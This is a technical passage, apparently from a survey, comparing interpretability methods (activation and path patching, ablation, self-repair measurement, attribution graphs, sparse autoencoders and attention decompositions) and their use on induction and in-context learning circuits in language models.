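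Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting either one breaks the answer. In a run on random words, restoring the head's output doesn't recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because its recorded value already reflects both words. Restoring a single component can therefore be enough to recover the answer even when earlier components did most of the computation.

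Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive how far the two directions differ. Let $Y(r, h)$ be the score when the model runs on prompt $r$ and the head's output comes from prompt $h$, with 1 for the good prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}_{\text{damage from corrupting}} - \underbrace{\big[Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\big]}_{\text{gain from restoring}} = I$$

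Here $I$ is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model, and has the same form as the interaction between contextualised keys and values. $I$ is zero if the head and the rest of the model have additive effects on the answer.

Restoring a head and corrupting it can give different estimates of its importance. One test used GPT-2 Small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task, including "name movers", which copy the right name to the last token. Restoring one name mover in the corrupted run raised the lead of the right name over the wrong one by 2.58 logits, while corrupting the same head in the normal run lowered the lead by only 0.29. Among the model's 144 heads, it ranked first by the effect of restoring and twelfth by the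 effect of corrupting.

### What the corrupted prompt decides

Patching can find only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. On the sentiment prompt, different changes would reveal different parts of in-context learning:

| Change to the prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| Swap the labels of the two demonstrations | The link between each kind of review and its label |
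| Replace "I like this movie" with an unfavourable review | The processing of the test input |
| Replace both labels with numbers | The set of possible labels |

A recognition head that promotes "positive" and "negative" equally in both runs would show no effect if the researcher only swapped the labels or changed the test review.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar gap with the name task. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, replacing one of the circuit's four induction heads did the second-most damage of all 144 heads. None of the four ranked in the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. After a swap, the original and corrupted prompts both repeat a name, so patching can't reveal heads that help detect the repetition.

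The choice of prompt also affects how well the two patching directions agree. The correlation between their rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads was 0.92 with swapped names but 0.51 with three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15. The interaction tends to be larger when the activations in the two runs differ more. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that changing the corruption method or the measure of success could change the results considerably.

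Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when looking for components, and a wide range of changes when checking a complete circuit.

### Changing only one route

Ordinary patching doesn't show which later components use a head's output. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* uses this procedure:

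1. Run the model on the good and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Run it on the good prompt with the sender's output from the corrupted run. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, let MLPs and normalisation recompute, and save the activation that the receiver would have had.
3. Run the good prompt once more, replace only the receiver's activation with the saved one, and measure the answer.

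In the induction circuit, the sender could be the previous-token head and the receiver could be the induction head's keys. Patching the route between them should disrupt the copying, while patching the route from the previous-token head to the induction head's values should have little effect. The change can travel from sender to receiver through the MLPs between them, but not through other heads.

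Path patching can also distinguish a head A that affects the answer only through head B from one whose contribution B merely strengthens or weakens. Patching A's direct route to the output has an effect only in the second case. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both.

### Two interchangeable heads

Suppose heads A and B form an OR gate, where the right token's logit is 4.0 if at least one head is intact and 0.5 if both are ablated. Ablating them one at a time gives each a score of zero, so a researcher who keeps only heads with an effect would discard both, even though ablating them together lowers the logit by 3.5.

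For any pair, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects and an interaction:

$$E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + I_{AB}$$

Here the sum is $0 + 0 + 3.5$. For the two heads of the induction circuit in the earlier invented case, which depended on each other in sequence, it would be $3.5 + 3.5 - 3.5$. Larger groups have one interaction term for every subset of two or more heads. If three heads are interchangeable, even removing them in pairs changes nothing, so a complete search has to cover all subsets. The number of ablated runs for each prompt rises quickly:

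| Heads removed at once | GPT-2 Small (144 heads) | Llama 3 8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 1,024 |
| Two | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Three | 487,344 | 178,433,024 |
| Every possible subset | About $2 \times 10^{43}$ | About $2 \times 10^{308}$ |

Gradient approximations are much cheaper. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing $a$ with $v$ from the slope of the score at the original activation:

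$$E(v) \approx (a - v) \cdot \nabla_a Y$$

One backward pass provides the slopes for all heads, but the estimate assumes that later components respond at the same rate however large the change is. If the invented logit is $0.5 + 3.5\min(1,\ s_A + s_B)$, where $s$ is 1 for a head in place and 0 for a missing one, the slope is zero when both heads are present, so the approximation misses both heads, just as single ablation does. Averaging the slope along a straight line from both heads missing to both in place would give each head 1.75.

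Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the cost by starting from a set $S$ of heads already known to matter. They measure how much the effect of removing another head $u$ grows once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \lVert z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}} \rVert^2 - \lVert z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}} \rVert^2$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the set $M$, and the norm gives more weight to likely tokens. If $S$ contains head A, the effect of removing head B rises from 0 to 3.5 logits. This difference includes every interaction between $u$ and the heads in $S$, but computing it takes only two runs per candidate and two shared runs.

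Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 Small. The set $S$ contained three name movers, and the aim was to search the other 141 heads for the eight that earlier work had listed as backups for those three. In the table, a score of 1 means every backup ranks above all the remaining heads, and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Name movers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each head alone | In place | 0.603 |
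| Attribution patching | In place | 0.650 |
| Averaged gradients (EAP-IG) | In place | 0.581 |
| Corrected gradients (AtP*) | In place | 0.665 |
| Gradients | Removed | 0.767 |
| Growth in effect | Both states compared | 0.941 |

The gradient methods examine only one state of the model, which is their main weakness here. When Gong and colleagues used gradients to compare two states, the score was 0.938. But the comparison needs the right starting set. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

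### How much of a removed effect returns?

In self-repair, later components partly make up for a missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later components restored about 70% of the drop in the top token's logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, and sometimes late MLPs that normally lower that logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables components during training, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

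Rushing and Nanda then removed single heads on ordinary text. They subtracted the change in the head's direct effect from the total change in the right token's logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

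Rushing and Nanda estimated that the change in the normalisation scale alone restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. They consider this figure rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values.

Normalisation seems less important in newer measurements. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. When Gong and colleagues froze it, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth. These percentages come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't show a trend, but in both cases something other than normalisation produced most of the response.

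Gong and colleagues also measured the recovery. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits, so their response helped preserve the answer. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

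Some heads on the list don't substitute for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four backups that most resemble the name movers and found that three had almost the same effect with or without them. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's total effect, whereas Gong and colleagues added up the direct contributions of all eight heads, and a few heads can account for most of an increase in that sum.

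None of these measurements used prompts with labelled demonstrations. The closest test is by Gong and colleagues, who studied copying from repeated sequences in eight other models. In all eight, adding the heads their method selected improved the circuit more than adding random heads did. It did better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### Backups and counterweights

A small effect after ablation can have two quite different causes. In these invented cases, a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component responds to it:

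| Later component | It adds, head in place | Total, head in place | It adds, head removed | Total, head removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Counterweight | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The backup starts contributing only when the head is missing, so the drop of 0.3 understates the head's normal contribution. The counterweight behaves like the later heads in GELU-4L that cancelled an earlier one. It stops cancelling when the head is removed, so 0.3 is the head's net contribution.

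Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair comes from counterweights. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

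The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 units. It was negative in 52 of them, so their support for the verdict increased as the neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

A straight line rules out a component that switches on suddenly, but not a backup whose contribution grows steadily as the head weakens. The better evidence for counterweights is that many of these units already opposed the verdict in the intact model, although others contributed almost nothing. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, which may have affected how many turned out to be counterweights. They also tested GPT-2 Small on the name task. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same kind of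 line, and all seven were counterweights. Neither task involves learning from demonstrations, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for in-context learning.

Components often oppose each other in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates of adjacent layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the updates tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's update up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell roughly in proportion.

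Removing part of a layer's update in these models therefore probably also removes some of the next layer's correction. But GPT-2 has backup heads and didn't show this pattern, so corrections between adjacent layers can't explain all self-repair.

### Does a proposed circuit reproduce the behaviour?

To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers keep its components, ablate everything else and compare the result with the intact model:

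$$F = Y(\text{all heads}) - Y(\text{circuit only})$$

A value of zero means the circuit reproduces the score. Bakalova and colleagues applied the same idea to connections between demonstrations. For the 26-head name circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured $F = 1.44$ logits, using corrupted outputs for the other 118 heads.

They also found that corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 logits, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads increase the right name's lead when the circuit is intact, but reduce it when the circuit is corrupted. Ablating them only while the circuit is intact would therefore miss the second effect.

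A completeness test checks whether the circuit responds to damage as the full model does. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both and compared the drops. The drops differed by 0.47 logits for a circuit without the backups, and by 0.24 after they added the eight heads whose effects grew most. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the difference to 0.18. But removing these eight from the full model matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely than removing the first eight did. A good score on one test therefore doesn't show that the circuit contains the right heads.

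Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, test individual paths instead of whole heads. They keep the original text on the paths that an explanation requires, feed unrelated text into the others, and calculate

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute change in loss, other paths corrupted}}{\text{mean absolute change in loss, all tested paths corrupted}}$$

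They applied this to the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. The paths into the induction heads' queries, keys and values each explained between 49% and 64% when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together. The score rose to 48.6% when they also let first-layer heads pass on information about the current token. The test is strict because it takes the absolute change at each token, so gains on some tokens can't offset losses on others. Two heads can therefore be essential to induction even when the simple description of what they read is far from complete.

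### The methods compared

In the last column, "kept" means that later heads can respond to the changed hidden state.

| Method | What changes | What may respond | What it can show | Dependence between heads and hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | Nothing | What a head adds directly to a logit | Ignored |
| Zero, mean or resampled ablation | One head's output | Everything after it | The net effect of that replacement, including self-repair | Kept |
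| Patching corrupted into good | An activation in the good run | Everything after it | Whether the activation is necessary, for that pair of prompts | Kept |
| Patching good into corrupted | An activation in the corrupted run | Everything after it | Whether the activation is sufficient, for that pair of prompts | Kept |
| Ablation with frozen attention patterns | One head's output | What later heads copy, and MLPs | The effect apart from changes in where later heads attend | Partly frozen |
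| Path patching | What a sender passes to a receiver | MLPs between them, then everything after the receiver | Whether that route matters | Frozen between sender and receiver, then kept |
| Gradient approximation | Nothing | Later components, at a constant rate | A quick estimate, best for small changes | Kept only as a linear estimate |
| Ablation of groups or subsets | Several heads' outputs | Everything after them | Interchangeable heads and other interactions | Kept |
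| Ablation after removing a known set | The set, then one more head | Everything after them | Which heads matter more without the set | Kept |
| Faithfulness test | Everything outside the circuit | The circuit | Whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, for that replacement | Kept inside the circuit, frozen outside |

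## Would smaller units than heads and hidden states explain more?

Smaller units can show which part of a hidden state makes a head attend to a token, and which part of a head's output carries a task. Most of these units come from a second network that only approximates the model, and researchers have tested few of them on prompts with demonstrations.

### Heads with several jobs and jobs with many heads

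*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. The model splits the year 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and from each newline to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Removing this head would disrupt all three behaviours.

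One task can also involve many heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the same model's heads to stop it from copying a name by induction. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, so other heads were probably compensating for the change.

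Hidden states are also mixtures of concepts. A network can represent more concepts than a hidden state has entries by giving the concepts nearly perpendicular directions, which Zhang and colleagues call superposition.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such a mixture into features, which are directions that ideally stand for one concept each. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a few entries of a large dictionary:

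$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ measures how active that feature is. Training reduces the error $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$ and penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP in an analysis.

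### Features for detecting and executing a task

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied these tools to Gemma-1 2B, an 18-layer model, on word tasks like those of Todd and colleagues. They averaged the hidden states at the arrows of prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small" to get a task vector. Passing this vector through a sparse autoencoder activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector triggered the task less well than the original. An average of many hidden states is very different from the data used to train the autoencoder.

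They therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ directly, adding the vector $v_\theta$ that the weights produce to zero-shot prompts and minimising

$$-\log p(y \mid x,\, v_\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

Across several Gemma models, this removed 50–80% of the active features and kept the vector's effect on the loss.

Like a trained task vector, a decomposition optimised for correct answers may include features that can trigger a task but play no part when the model reads demonstrations. A feature's activity in ordinary prompts is better evidence of its role. Many of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8% of these features' total activation was at the arrows, just before an answer. In ordinary text, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". Adding one task-execution feature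 to zero-shot prompts usually helped with only one task or a few closely related ones.

To find what activates these features, they ranked features by a gradient estimate of how much removing each one would change the answer. They treated the same feature at an arrow and at an output word as separate nodes of the circuit. They found task-detection features, which are active where a demonstration completes the task, such as at "cold" in "hot → cold". Output words accounted for 96.8% of the detection features' activation. These features worked best in layer 11, one layer before the execution features. Attention heads carry information from the output words to later arrows, where both heads and MLPs help activate the execution features.

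Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the circuit $C$ by setting all other nodes in the layers they searched to zero:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the measure of performance, $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model without any of these nodes. Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. The search started at the eleventh layer, partly because gradient estimates were less accurate in earlier layers, so the circuits don't explain how those layers process the demonstrations. Removing a task's most important nodes until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 did little damage to performance on unrelated tasks.

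They also removed each task's strongest detection feature and measured the activity of its strongest execution feature. That activity fell substantially on most tasks, but only slightly on naming people's professions and putting verbs in the "-ing" form.

Because this last test kept the attention patterns fixed, it shows that heads copy information about the task from output words to arrows, but not whether detection features also affect which demonstrations the heads attend to. That omission could matter on ambiguous prompts, where contextualisation improved function vectors mainly by changing where heads attend.

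### What attribution graphs leave out

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to whole models with attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to one particular output. They replaced a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they froze the attention weights and normalisation scales. The input to a feature $t$ is then a sum over earlier nodes:

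$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is a sum over every route from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and residual connections. Each term is one edge of the graph. The nodes also include token embeddings and "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by only 20%.

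For a route through a single head, the weight has the form

$$w_{s \to t} = \alpha\; r_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s$$

where $d_s$ is the direction that $s$ writes and $r_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The attention weight $\alpha$ is a fixed number, so the graph includes what the head copied but nothing about why it attended there.

Induction shows how much this leaves out. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how "Aunt" led the model to that token. Ablation with frozen attention has the same gap. In a sentiment prompt, such a graph could connect a demonstration's label to the answer without showing how the model compared the reviews. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are "essentially useless" for many prompts for this reason. *Latent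 Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes attention in its feature circuits and notes the same omission.

### Dividing an attention score among features

An attention score multiplies two hidden states, so it divides into pairs of features in the same way as it divides into an earlier head's contribution and everything else. If token $i$ has features $d_k$ with activations $f_k$, and token $s$ has features $d_m$ with activations $g_m$, then

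$$x_i^\top M x_s = \sum_{k,m} f_k\, g_m\; d_k^\top M d_m + \text{terms with biases and errors}, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that each $d_k^\top M d_m$ depends only on weights. It is the same for every prompt, and only the activations change. But the number of terms grows quickly. With 100 active features at each token, a single score in one head has 10,000 pairs.

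Kamath and colleagues used this division to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced edges only between adjacent layers. As a result, they lost the linear treatment of MLPs that transcoders allow.

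On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found both steps of the induction circuit:

1. At the first "Sally", heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". They copy information from "Aunt", which activates features at "Sally" for a token that follows "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it has a feature for names of aunts and uncles.

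Kamath and colleagues then removed that last feature from the keys of the important heads and left the values unchanged. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is direct evidence that a particular part of a hidden state determines where heads attend. Removing a whole head or replacing a whole hidden state could not provide such evidence.

One head can combine several such matches. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" matched a feature for tokens that follow "Mary", and features for aunts and uncles matched separately. Either match could raise attention to "Sue".

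The method explains individual attention scores, but the attention a token gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but 12% if that token scores 5. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the other tokens' scores too, but have no automatic way to identify which ones matter. They named in-context learning as a subject for future work.

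### Matching by meaning

HeadVis, the 2026 tool, combines these attributions with examples of what a head does across ordinary text. One induction head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the newline after "dream". The query represents the "-ea" sound, and the key represents a newline after an "ee" sound. The head matches similar sounds instead of identical words, but it copies the newline literally, by making a newline more likely. A head that copies the label of a similar review would also have to match loosely.

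Another head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a". An earlier head has copied features about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian organisation. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A list of attended tokens could not explain this, because the relevant information in the hidden state of "a" was unrelated to the word itself.

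The example closest to labelled demonstrations involves a head that Kamath and colleagues had studied in multiple-choice questions. It also takes part in sentiment classification and dialogues. In all three settings, it seems to copy content from a token that the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think the head does one general job, but they based that view on a handful of examples and are not fully convinced.

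Attributions for single examples can also miss a rule's limits. Based on them, the head with three behaviours appeared to handle all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Splitting the heads themselves

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which is rarely active and writes along one direction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these heads with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query-key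 pairs accounted for 90% of the attribution of a graph's edges, but the resulting explanation applies to the altered model.

A head also has parts that need no training to find. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of matrices of rank one:

$$M = \sum_r \sigma_r\, p_r q_r^\top, \qquad x_i^\top M x_s = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(p_r \cdot x_i)(q_r \cdot x_s)$$

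Each term, or channel, is large only if both tokens have a substantial component along its two directions. The division into channels is exact, and a head that works with 128 entries has at most 128 of them. The experiments with word lists and sentence templates show, for instance, that male names affect the hidden state of "he" more than that of "she".

It is less clear that a channel corresponds to one concept. In a toy model, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that a few channels accounted for an attention score only when the tokens contained features of interest, which supports reading the channels as features. But the directions $p_r$ must be orthogonal, while features in superposition need not be, and a head may respond to far more than 128 features. Some channels therefore probably mix several features.

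### Subtracting a head's average behaviour

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* divides a head's output into what one would expect from the tokens alone and what depends on the particular prompt. Let $\bar A_{st}$ be the average attention that a head gives from token type $s$, such as a colon, to token type $t$ when both occur in a text. Let $\mu_t$ be the average vector that the head would copy from $t$. If each type occurs once, the predicted output for a prompt $X$ is

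$$\hat a = \sum_{t \in X} \hat\alpha_t\, \mu_t, \qquad \hat\alpha_t = \frac{\bar A_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} \bar A_{st'}}$$

Suppose the colon usually gives "hot" 2% of its attention and "cold" 6%. If these are the only tokens it can attend to, the predicted weights are 0.25 and 0.75, whichever word comes first. A related prediction, averaged over a large body of text, matched the actual average outputs of attention layers fairly well. After subtracting the component shared by all token types, the mean cosine similarity was between 0.78 and 0.87 in five models.

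The difference between a head's actual output $a$ and the prediction has two parts:

$$a - \hat a = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \hat\alpha_t)\, v_t + \sum_t \hat\alpha_t\,(v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $v_t$ are the actual attention weight and copied vector. The first part comes from unusual attention and the second from unusual content. The first part also includes the whole interaction between the two, $(\alpha_t - \hat\alpha_t)(v_t - \mu_t)$, so the division doesn't treat attention and content equally.

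Replacing every head's output with its prediction raised Gemma-2 2B's loss by 18.02 nats on prompts with demonstrations, compared with 2.36 on ordinary text. But a large departure from the prediction doesn't by itself indicate in-context learning. In the same model, the part due to attention was larger on random tokens (0.33) than with demonstrations (0.29), while the part due to content was smaller (0.08 compared with 0.21).

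The researchers ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by their average departure from the prediction. Three induction heads were in the top 20, but the previous-token heads that provide their input were near the bottom. A previous-token head always follows the same rule, so its average output reflects which words tend to follow one another. The ranking therefore misses the first half of the induction circuit.

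For each task, they also measured how far each head's average output at the final colon departed from the prediction. They chose the ten heads with the largest departures and added up these departures to make a function vector. The table compares this method with Todd and colleagues' method, which chooses heads by patching and adds up their average outputs. It gives zero-shot accuracy in Gemma-2 2B for every combination of the two methods.

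| Task | Heads chosen by patching, average outputs | Heads chosen by patching, departures | Heads chosen by departure, average outputs | Heads chosen by departure, departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
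| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The two complete methods, in the first and last columns of numbers, average 38% and 39%, but they differ by up to 90 percentage points on individual tasks. The selections shared only two or three heads out of ten, and the heads chosen by departure were in earlier layers. In GPT-J, where the selections shared four to seven heads, the methods performed about equally well.

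For heads chosen by patching, subtracting the prediction helped or made no difference on all six tasks, with an average of 58%. Part of an ordinary function vector therefore seems to hurt performance. With the other heads, the subtraction never helped. The departure method needs only one run per prompt, but its success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another.

### The costs of a dictionary

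A dictionary of features never reproduces the model perfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest set of transcoders, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Error nodes in an attribution graph correct for this mismatch, but nothing in the graph explains where their contents come from. In the graph for one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the prompt's tokens were error nodes. Prompts with scrambled words or arbitrary labels could cause similar trouble, because dictionaries are trained mainly on ordinary text.

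A graph that gives the right output may still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared the results with what their graphs predicted. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse after many more.

The features also depend on the dictionary's size. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Kharlapenko and colleagues often found several competing detection or execution features for one task, so the number of features in a circuit depends partly on the dictionary.

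Trained features don't always improve on the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) scored attribution graphs by how much of the computation they capture without error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than an equal number of neurons, but another didn't. For attention, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of the parameters in He and colleagues' small heads end up unused, though a better starting point for training sharply reduces that fraction.

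The most detailed feature circuit for in-context learning still comes from one two-billion-parameter model on simple word tasks, and the test that links detection to execution kept attention frozen. On prompts with ambiguous demonstrations, researchers could break the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, then remove the most important features from the keys alone. If attention moved away from the unambiguous demonstrations, this would identify which features in their hidden states had caused the heads to attend to them.
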